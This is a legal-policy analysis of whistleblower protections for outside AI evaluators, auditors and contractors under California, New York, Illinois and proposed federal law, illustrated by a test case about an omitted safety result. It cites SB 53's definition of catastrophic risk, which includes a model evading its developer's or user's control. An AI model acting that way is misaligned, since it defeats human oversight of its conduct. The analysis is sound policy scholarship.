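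Any employee may report a suspected violation of law under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 expanded what employees can report by creating new duties for AI developers. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. No developer covered by the law may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who believes that a published safety claim is false can now report it to a government agency as a possible legal violation.

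Covered employees may also report dangers that involve no violation of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI considers it unclear who this covers. The definition might include everyone in information security or only part of the safety team.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

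- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A tester would often struggle to apply this definition. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however much damage it does. Nobody can reliably calculate such numbers for a new model, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

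The law is narrow, but it does protect employees who report problems before harm occurs. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a legal violation that has hurt nobody. Some critics have described the law as narrower than this. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it gives no protection before harm occurs, partly because most critical safety incidents involve actual injury or damage. But the law uses its list of incidents to determine which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report.

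The protected channels also differ. Covered employees can report danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 allows reports of violations to any government or law enforcement agency and to people with suitable authority inside the company. Neither provision expressly protects disclosures to the press.

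Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors receive the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse them. A director may therefore learn of a danger through this process but not be protected for reporting it to the attorney general.

An employee who sues benefits from the two-step test that Ganz and Koch favour, and the court can order temporary relief and award legal fees. The Labor Commissioner can also impose a fine for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation, while a large developer that misleads the public about its safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. A large developer has revenue of at least $500 million a year, so $10,000 is at most 0.002% of its annual revenue. A lawsuit for damages is probably a better deterrent.

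SB 53 gives outside evaluators only the right that any member of the public has, to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. The law does not prohibit retaliation against an outsider who reports this way. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts contractors, consultants and external auditors among the well-qualified people whom the law leaves out.

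### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Few companies are known to meet these conditions. According to LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large. Anthropic was not on the list, although in its letter supporting the bill it had described itself as a frontier developer that the bill would govern. Other companies may have become frontier developers since January, because a company qualifies as soon as it starts training one sufficiently large model.

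Developers do not always publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders may not know whether the law applies. This is a problem for whistleblowers because leaving a bad test result out of a safety report does not violate SB 53 if the developer is below the threshold. An employee who reports such an omission must rely on another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

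### When a contractor might count as an employee

In California, a worker whose contract calls them an independent contractor may still be an employee under the law. Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, a person who provides services for pay is generally an employee unless the company proves that the person is free from its control, does work outside the usual course of its business, and customarily runs an independent business in the same kind of work. Lawyers call this the ABC test. The code exempts some professional services and business-to-business contracts, for which courts use an older test based mainly on whether the company has the right to control the work.

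LawAI thinks that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees. A long-term safety tester has some good arguments under the ABC test. Testing models before release is plausibly part of an AI developer's usual business, and a tester with only one client may have no independent business. A developer that also sets the hours and assigns the tasks will have trouble proving that the tester is free from its control. A tester found to be an employee would probably also be a covered employee, since the job is to assess risk.

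The argument is much weaker for a biologist who runs a consultancy with many clients and spends two weeks testing a model. It fails for Labenz, who was unpaid, because the ABC test applies to people who work for pay. Even a long-term contractor would take a risk by relying on it when deciding whether to report, because they may not learn whether they were protected until they have lost the work and sued.

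Employees of an evaluation organisation are in a different position because they already have an employer, the organisation, which hires them, pays them and decides what they work on. The developer gives the organisation access to a model and usually has no say over anyone's salary or hours. In theory two companies can employ the same person jointly, and researchers who work in a developer's offices under its supervision would have the strongest claim to this. To win, however, a researcher would have to show that they took instructions from the developer, which would undermine the evaluation by showing that the evaluator was hardly independent.

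### New York's broader coverage of contractors

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects some individual contractors. Since 2022 its definition of "employee" has included natural persons hired as independent contractors to carry out work that furthers an employer's business, provided they are not employers themselves. A freelance tester whom a developer pays to look for dangerous behaviour fits this description well. The definition excludes consultants who employ staff, as well as evaluation organisations, which are not natural persons.

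Section 740 also covers more kinds of danger than SB 53. A worker may report a suspected violation of law, or conduct that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that it covers significant harm to a single person. Before going to a public body, a contractor must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger and a reasonable fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence.

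New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, relies on section 740 to protect whistleblowers. The version of the bill that California's Assembly committee compared with SB 53 in July 2025 had its own protections for employees and contractors. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, New York had decided to rely on its existing law instead, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Section 740 protects contractors better than a copy of California's final text would have.

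In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to come forward. They can file confidential complaints through a secure portal. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm tells companies to expect reports from contractors as well as current and former employees. The firm lists several laws that James could enforce, including the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027, and existing laws on data security and hacking.

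James's request gives people somewhere to report, but it does not extend section 740 to anyone new. An outside evaluator may mistakenly take the request to mean that the law protects them if they report.

### The test case in both states

In the test case, an evaluation organisation loses access and dismisses a researcher who reported a result the developer had omitted. The table shows the likely position in each state, including variants in which someone else makes the report.

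| Claim | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher against the evaluation organisation | Possible under section 1102.5, if the omission appears to violate a law | Doubtful, because the report is about another company |
| Researcher against the developer | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Evaluation organisation against the developer | No | No |
| Paid individual contractor against the developer | Only if the contractor is legally an employee | Likely, if the report concerns a violation or a specific danger |
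| Unpaid adviser against the developer | No | Unlikely |
| Director against the developer | Unlikely | Unlikely |

California's general law may help the researcher more than New York's. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation of law, even if the employer did not commit it. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court accepted that the section can cover reports about other people's wrongdoing. The section also applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, so the organisation could not defeat the claim by arguing that the researcher was hired to find bad results. New York's section 740, by contrast, refers to an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the evaluation organisation did not write the misleading safety report.

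For the Californian claim, the researcher still needs reasonable cause to believe that the omission broke the law, but does not have to prove that it did. If the developer is large and the test was part of the assessments under its published framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the result. Leaving the result out might also have made the report misleading. The developer could reply that a summary need not include every figure, or that it left out an unreliable number in good faith. The researcher will have trouble showing reasonable cause if the developer is below the computing threshold or the result had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

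The organisation could still argue that the loss of access left the researcher with no work, but it would need clear and convincing evidence. This could be difficult if it moved colleagues from the same project to other work. The researcher might also sue for wrongful dismissal at common law, which, as Luskin points out, protects California employees from dismissals that violate public policy.

Neither state gives the researcher a clear claim against the developer that caused the dismissal. Even if the researcher wins, the non-profit pays the damages and the developer loses nothing. The non-profit cannot recover its access either. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have prevented the developer from enforcing a secrecy clause against the researcher or the non-profit, but it would not have required the developer to keep working with them.

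An individual contractor's protection depends heavily on the state. A freelance tester in New York who loses a contract after reporting the omission can sue if they reasonably believed that it hid a substantial and specific danger. From January 2027, they may also be able to argue that the omission violates the RAISE Act. In California, the same tester must first prove that they were an employee. The July draft would have protected them simply for being a contractor who worked on catastrophic risk.

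## California and Illinois laws on AI auditors

A year after California left contractors out of SB 53, it passed two laws that regulate outside auditors. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, while SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise. AB 1405's whistleblower clause protects an auditor's employees only when they report the auditor. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but it has no registry.

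### The auditor registry

As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines an AI auditor as any individual or business that examines AI models or systems for a third party. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

This definition clearly covers a check on whether a large developer has followed its SB 53 safety framework. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is harder to classify, because it examines the model rather than the developer's controls. A non-profit that tests models for its own research could also argue that it does not act on behalf of a third party. METR and similar organisations may therefore be able to do much of their current work without registering.

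Registered auditors must be independent of the developer. They may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the developer that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though they may accept a reasonable fee. They may not staff an audit with anyone who, as an employee of the developer, had material responsibility for its subject in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the developer until they have finished. The 2025 draft was stricter and made auditors wait 12 months before accepting such a job. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

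The auditor must give the developer a signed report that covers the scope and results of the audit, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. It could therefore be a valuable record of what a developer refused to show, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An early version of SB 53 would have sent audit results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Financial auditors must sometimes report a client's illegal acts, but AB 1405 does not require registered AI auditors to report a developer's misconduct to the authorities.

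### AB 1405's whistleblower clause

Under the whistleblower clause, section 11549.83(g) of the Government Code, a registered auditor may not prevent an employee from giving information to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or from filing a misconduct report on the registry's website. The auditor may not use a secrecy clause in the employee's contract to prevent these disclosures, and it may not retaliate against an employee who makes them.

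Both prohibitions apply only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows the auditor is "out of compliance with the requirements of this chapter", meaning AB 1405's own rules for auditors. They therefore protect an employee who reports that the auditor concealed a conflict of interest or omitted a gap in its access from the audit report, but not one who reports that the developer misled the public or built a dangerous model.

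As a result, the clause is least useful to employees of conscientious auditors. Suppose a developer refuses to hand over some test logs. If the auditor leaves this out of its report, an employee can tell the attorney general about the omission, which also reveals the developer's refusal. If the auditor records the refusal and the developer ignores the report, the employee has nothing to report under the clause because the auditor has done nothing wrong.

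The clause also places no obligations on developers, so they can still end the auditor's access or sue over a breach of the access agreement.

Freelancers who work for an auditor may not count as "employees" under the clause. AB 1405 gives self-employed auditors all the duties of an auditor but does not protect them as whistleblowers.

AB 1405 gives an employee no express right to sue. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the registry, can investigate the auditor, remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. An employee who wants lost wages would have to rely on another law, such as section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

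TechNet and other industry groups argued in 2025 that the clause was unnecessary because section 1102.5 and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected employees. Their letter, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), also warned that duplicate rules could confuse people about where to report. They were largely right about section 1102.5, since an auditor that breaks AB 1405 has violated state law. But the clause adds the threat of losing registration, which would bar an auditor from covered audits starting in 2029.

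### The confidentiality rule that disappeared

AB 1405 originally had a confidentiality rule for auditors. The April 2025 version let an auditor disclose a developer's confidential information only with the developer's written permission or in one of these situations:

- a court could enforce a subpoena or summons for it;
- the auditor needed it to defend itself in a case the developer had brought;
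- a state or federal regulator had made an official inquiry;
- the auditor was selling or merging its practice, and the parties had signed a secrecy agreement;
- the auditor was consulting another enrolled auditor;
- a professional body was reviewing the auditor's standards or ethics;
- state or federal law specifically permitted the disclosure.

A later amendment deleted the confidentiality rule and all its exceptions, and postponed the registry from 2027 to 2029. It left the whistleblower clause, which had been in the same section, almost unchanged. It is not publicly clear why the Legislature dropped the confidentiality rule. Industry groups had wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality "unless legally compelled to disclose", according to their letter opposing the bill.

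Because of the deletion, an auditor who volunteers evidence of a developer's misconduct to the attorney general would at most break its contract. Under the draft, the auditor would have broken state law unless another law specifically permitted the disclosure. But the deletion also removed the exception for official inquiries, which an auditor could have cited when a regulator asked questions. The access agreement now largely determines what an auditor can say. OpenAI's published terms, for example, might not let an auditor answer an informal request from a regulator.

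The Government Operations Agency could fix some of this. AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards of professional conduct for auditors, so it could write a new confidentiality rule with an exception that lets auditors report serious danger to the authorities. It is uncertain whether such a rule would override a developer's contract.

### Voluntary verifiers

SB 813 creates a second tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The agency will designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, this status builds on registration under AB 1405, so the whistleblower clause should also apply to these organisations' employees. Neither law requires a developer to get an audit.

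Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer for outside review. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Developers still have a reason to pay for an audit, and to prefer an auditor who is likely to approve of them.

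Verifiers must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, changes in their governance, and funding that could affect their independence. These reports should help the state notice a verifier that depends too heavily on one developer. But they mainly cover the verifiers themselves and do not replace reports of what a verifier finds at a particular company.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

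Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved up deadlines in both. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. Mondaq's summary gives the May date for the registry in one passage, but the order sets that date only for the verifiers' criteria.

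The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory. For 13 months, from December 2027 to January 2029, an evaluation organisation can choose whether to register, and the whistleblower clause will protect its employees only if it does.

Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether large developers should have to host verifiers on site for periodic audits. The order does not mention protecting those verifiers from retaliation.

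The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the deadline. It recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. These recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature passes them.

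The report also recommends extending California's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would reverse much of the narrowing of SB 53. It would help a freelance tester, but the article does not say whether it would cover a verifier's employees. They work for a contractor without being contractors themselves, so a bill would have to name contractors' employees, as SB 1047 did, to avoid the kind of uncertainty that already surrounds evaluation organisations.

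The duty to give regulators unredacted findings might protect verifiers better than a whistleblower clause. If every verifier had to report this way, a developer could hardly accuse one of betraying its confidence, and individual researchers would less often have to decide whether to go to the authorities alone. A researcher would still need protection if the verifier left something out of its findings, or if the developer pressed the verifier to fire the researcher. AB 1405's clause could cover a researcher who reports an omission, but it would not stop a developer from pressing for the firing.

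### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its annual audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of state requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

The developer hires the auditor and must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The audit assesses whether the developer has substantially followed the law, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the California committee's summary of the bill, the report must include material deviations from the law, the reasons for them, and a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and name the people who worked on the audit.

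The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the auditor's report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of it. An auditor can therefore include a serious finding in the report, where officials can read it, and not have to become a whistleblower. The summary of the law does not specify whether the auditor must send officials the report or they must request it. If they must request it, a critical report could go unread for some time.

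| | California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | California, November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, from training to deployment |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Which officials can see the full findings? | None by right | The attorney general and the emergency management agency | State regulators |

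Illinois law may offer little protection to an auditor's employee who wants to report something outside the official audit. The California committee describes Illinois's SB 315 as largely mirroring California's SB 53. If its whistleblower terms are as narrow as SB 53's, they will protect some of the developer's employees but not the auditor's. Illinois's general whistleblower statute is also poorly suited to such reports, because it concerns the activities of the employee's own employer.

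Naming the audit staff makes them accountable for their work, but it also gives the developer a short list of suspects if someone later takes information to the authorities that was not in the report.

### When the audited company pays

In both states the developer chooses its auditor and normally pays for the audit, which evaluators describe as a problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in". She wonders what they avoid saying. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

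AB 1405 only partly addresses auditors' financial dependence on the developers they audit. It bans financial interests that could impair an auditor's judgement, but a reasonable fee does not by itself count as one. The law sets no limit on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client, though an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer might still break the general rule on independence. The law's treatment of free computing credits is also unclear. Credits used for the audit may count as part of the fee, while credits for the auditor's other research look more like a financial interest.

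Auditors would still face some pressure without the fee. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the companies.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next payment, but a developer that could still choose its evaluator would keep much of its influence. The November recommendations suggest that California consider having the state assign evaluations to auditors. That seems more promising, because a developer could not then punish a critical auditor by hiring another one.

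More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. The signers also suggest that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. Several groups with equal access would make it harder to blame one evaluator for bad news, and each group could check the others' conclusions.

Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation would also generally let evaluators publish their concerns about the developer's risk report and conduct during the review, though they would have to protect information such as a model's architecture. Evaluators with this right would often have less need for a whistleblower law. The Assembly committee quotes the proposal, but neither AB 1405 nor the committee's account of the Illinois bill includes such a right.

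Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. This could make staff less willing to help an evaluator. But a voluntary system gives evaluators access only as long as developers allow it, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to uncover what developers would prefer to hide.

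### The test case under the auditor laws

AB 1405's whistleblower clause would probably not help the researcher in the test case. The evaluation organisation may not be a registered auditor, since it tested a model and did not necessarily audit the developer's compliance. Even if it is registered, the researcher reported that the developer left a result out of its safety report, which is not a violation by the auditor. The researcher's best claim in California is still the one against the organisation under section 1102.5.

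If the organisation also left the result out of its own audit report, perhaps to keep its access, the researcher could report the organisation to the attorney general. The clause would then prohibit the organisation from dismissing the researcher for doing so. The developer could still end the organisation's access, and AB 1405 would give neither the researcher nor the organisation a claim against the developer.

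The clause does not protect a paid individual contractor who audits the developer directly, because the contractor is the auditor and has no employer to report. An unpaid adviser who helps the developer decide what to publish is probably not an auditor, and a director certainly is not.

In Illinois, the outcome depends on why the organisation tested the model. If it was conducting the 2028 annual audit and SB 315 required the developer to disclose the test result, the omission could belong in the audit report as a material deviation. State officials could then learn of it from the report, and the researcher might not need to disclose it separately. The developer could still hire a different auditor the following year. If the organisation was testing the model under a voluntary access agreement, the audit rules would not apply, and the researcher would probably have no claim against the developer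 for ending access.

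## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect AI whistleblowers in every state. It would cover individual contractors as well as employees, and reports of serious danger as well as illegal conduct. In its current form, however, it would probably not stop a developer from retaliating against an evaluation organisation or its staff. In July 2026 two non-profit groups proposed amendments that would prevent this. Until Congress acts, outside evaluators have to rely on older federal laws about trade secrets, government contracts and fraud.

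### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. Grassley's main concern was severance and non-disclosure agreements that keep AI employees from talking to the government. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office blames these agreements for a "chilling effect" and reports that 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee in charge of the bill to support it.

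*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Kokotajlo's dispute was with his own employer, and the bill suits people in his position much better than it suits outsiders.

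In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains that any single senator can block this fast procedure. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, and half of the Senate bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so someone could well reintroduce it.

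### What a person could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which means either a violation of federal law related to AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

The bill has no computing threshold. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, warns that it would apply to "just about any AI system". This would help whistleblowers because, unlike under California's SB 53, they would not need to know how much computing power a developer had used.

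The bill covers only violations of federal law, which is a problem for the researcher in the test case because the laws that require developers to publish safety reports are state laws. Leaving out a result would be an AI violation only if it also broke a federal rule, such as the general ban on deceiving consumers. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover violations of state AI laws too.

Congress could also close this gap by creating federal safety duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require companies that train the most advanced models to publish information about those models, report incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. A misleading safety report might then violate federal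 law, in which case the whistleblower bill would cover it.

Without a federal violation, the researcher would have to rely on the bill's protection for reporting dangers. Gitau and colleagues object that the words "failure to appropriately respond" appear in no other federal whistleblower law and require the whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. A developer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. The burden may be somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But an outside evaluator often has little basis for a belief about the developer's response. Nathan Labenz could see what GPT-4 did when he tested it, but OpenAI would not tell him its plans for controlling stronger models.

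The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It also protects internal reports, but only to a supervisor or someone else at the whistleblower's own employer who can deal with the problem. A researcher at an evaluation organisation would therefore be protected if they told their manager, but not if they used the developer's hotline, even though the developer is the company that could fix the problem.

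### Who counts as a covered individual and an employer

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect outsiders from retaliation only if they are "covered individuals" and the party retaliating is an "employer". Covered individuals include current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is a person or organisation engaged in commerce that "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work.

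A freelance tester paid by a developer clearly meets both definitions. Unlike in California, the tester would not have to prove that they were really an employee.

An employee of an evaluation organisation is also a covered individual, and the organisation is the employer because it pays them. The bill appears to protect the researcher in the test case against dismissal by the organisation, even though the researcher's report was about another company. Unlike New York's section 740, the bill covers violations no matter who commits them.

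The researcher's position against the developer is much weaker, because the developer does not pay them. But the bill's wording is loose enough that a lawyer would try to argue that the developer is liable. The developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and the bill forbids employers to discharge a covered individual "directly or indirectly", which might include pressing an evaluation organisation to fire someone. A court would probably reject this argument, since the definition of "employer" seems to describe a relationship between a company and the people who work for it.

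The words "pays any compensation" probably exclude unpaid work. OpenAI apparently paid some of its GPT-4 testers, but not Labenz. If the bill had been law, it would have protected the paid testers but not him, even though they did the same work. He might have argued that early access to the model was compensation, but he already had that access as a customer. Free computing credits raise a similar question, because a developer that gives them to an organisation such as METR is not paying the researcher.

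Directors are normally neither employees nor contractors. The definition of a covered individual "includes" those two groups and does not expressly exclude others, so a director could argue that they are covered, though the argument is not a strong one.

### Enforcement and contracts

A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The bill uses the two-step burden-of-proof test that Ganz and Koch favour. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees, but the bill offers no whistleblower awards.

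Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not force disputes over them into private arbitration. Gitau and colleagues read this to mean that an employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an employee who made a protected report. But they point out that the clause helps only people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, while many others would believe the agreement and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues would therefore make it illegal to impose or maintain an agreement that employees could reasonably understand to forbid reporting, an idea they take from the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17.

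The clause would give less protection to an evaluation organisation. The access agreement is a contract between the organisation and the developer, and the bill gives the organisation no rights that the agreement could waive. If the organisation's researcher gave confidential test results to a regulator, the developer could still try to sue the organisation for breach of contract.

### The amendments that AIWI and CARMA propose

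Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps people at AI companies raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Four of their proposed changes are mainly about outside evaluators.

AIWI and CARMA propose replacing "covered individual" with "covered person", which in federal law includes organisations. This change alone would not help much, because an unpaid evaluation organisation would still be neither an employee nor a paid contractor.

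Their most important change would extend the definition to anyone an employer has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. Payment would no longer matter, so an unpaid adviser would qualify after signing a confidentiality agreement, though not with only a spoken understanding. It is less clear whether the researcher in the test case would qualify, because the organisation signed the agreement. If the developer approves each team member or gives them individual accounts, it has plainly granted them access. Otherwise, it could argue that it granted access only to the organisation. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding the words "and its staff".

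The definition of "employer" would also include any entity that can influence a covered person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. The developer in the test case would qualify because it controls the researcher's access to the model. The researcher would then have a claim against the company that caused the dismissal.

A covered person could go directly to federal court if a complaint to the Department of Labor was not appropriate for them, but the proposal does not specify who decides whether it is appropriate. The time saved could matter a great deal, since a developer may release a model well before 180 days have passed. However, a lawsuit is expensive, and a researcher with little money might prefer to let the department investigate first.

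| Claim in the test case | Bill as introduced | With the AIWI and CARMA changes |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher against the evaluation organisation | Likely, if the omission suggests a federal violation or a neglected danger | Likely, and a violation of a state AI law would also count |
| Researcher against the developer | Unlikely | Likely, if the developer "granted access" to the researcher |
| Evaluation organisation against the developer | No | Doubtful |
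| Paid individual contractor against the developer | Likely | Likely |
| Unpaid adviser against the developer | Unlikely | Possible, with a written agreement |
| Director against the developer | Doubtful | Possible, if a written agreement gave access to the information |

The organisation's claim would remain doubtful because the bill forbids retaliation for something "done by the covered individual". In the test case, the organisation reported nothing and lost its access because of what its researcher did. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who help someone else to report. That could cover an organisation that supported its researcher, but the one in the test case dismissed the researcher.

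The bill also forbids discrimination only in the "terms and conditions" of employment or of work as an independent contractor. This may not cover ending an unpaid access agreement. AIWI and CARMA propose adding harm to a worker's immigration status to this part of the bill, but not loss of access, which is the most likely form of retaliation against an evaluator. Congress would need to name loss of access in the bill. The bill's award of double back pay would also not help an unpaid evaluator, though a court could perhaps order the developer to restore access under the provision for "any other appropriate remedy".

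Gitau and colleagues cite two precedents for covering people who work for someone other than the wrongdoer: 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects federal contractors' staff, and the Supreme Court's decision on contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR*. The federal contractor law is good support for protecting an outside firm's employees, but weaker support for making the developer liable, because it mainly protects employees against their own employer rather than that employer's client. It also applies where there is federal money, and an unpaid access agreement between two private organisations may not involve any.

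### What the amendments would cost developers

Two other AIWI and CARMA proposals might have a larger drawback. One would treat any prohibited action within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. This window is fairly narrow for permanent employees, but outside testing is often short. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, lasts six weeks. If an assessor reported something during an engagement that short, the developer would probably decide within the 90 days whether to invite the team back, and would have to be ready to justify a refusal.

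The other proposal would add a fine of up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, that is up to $50 million, compared with $10,000 for retaliation under SB 53. Some individuals who knowingly retaliated could also go to prison. A developer would take penalties this large seriously, but because outside access is mostly voluntary, it might also respond by giving access to fewer people. Mandatory audits, like those Illinois will require from 2028, would make it harder to restrict access.

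The access-based definition might also cover too many people. Developers routinely let business customers try unreleased products under written agreements, and each of these customers would become a covered person. So would a cloud computing company that hosted an unreleased model, or a rival that tested one as part of an exchange. Lawyers and consultants who receive safety information under an engagement letter would seem to qualify too, which raises the candour argument that clients will tell their advisers less. Because the bill protects only a "lawful act", it might not protect a lawyer who broke a legal duty of secrecy, but clients can't be sure of that.

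The broad definition of "employer" has a similar problem. A foundation that funds an evaluation through a grant agreement can influence the evaluator's work under a written contract, so it might become liable for ending the grant even if it had no connection to the developer.

Most of these people would never have a claim, since they would need to report a violation or a danger to a protected recipient and then face retaliation for it. Still, Congress could reduce the uncertainty by covering only people who receive access in order to test a system or assess its safety, as California's SB 1047 did. This limit would protect METR's researchers and most red-team members, and leave out ordinary customers and hosting companies. A consultant hired to advise on safety would remain a difficult case.

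### What federal law offers now

Three existing federal laws could help some outside evaluators.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Effect on a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Individuals | A suspected violation of law, in confidence, to an official or a lawyer | Blocks trade-secret claims, but not necessarily contract claims |
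| Contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Staff of federal contractors and grantees | Waste, abuse or violations connected with a federal contract or grant, and specific dangers to health or safety | No agreement can waive the protection |
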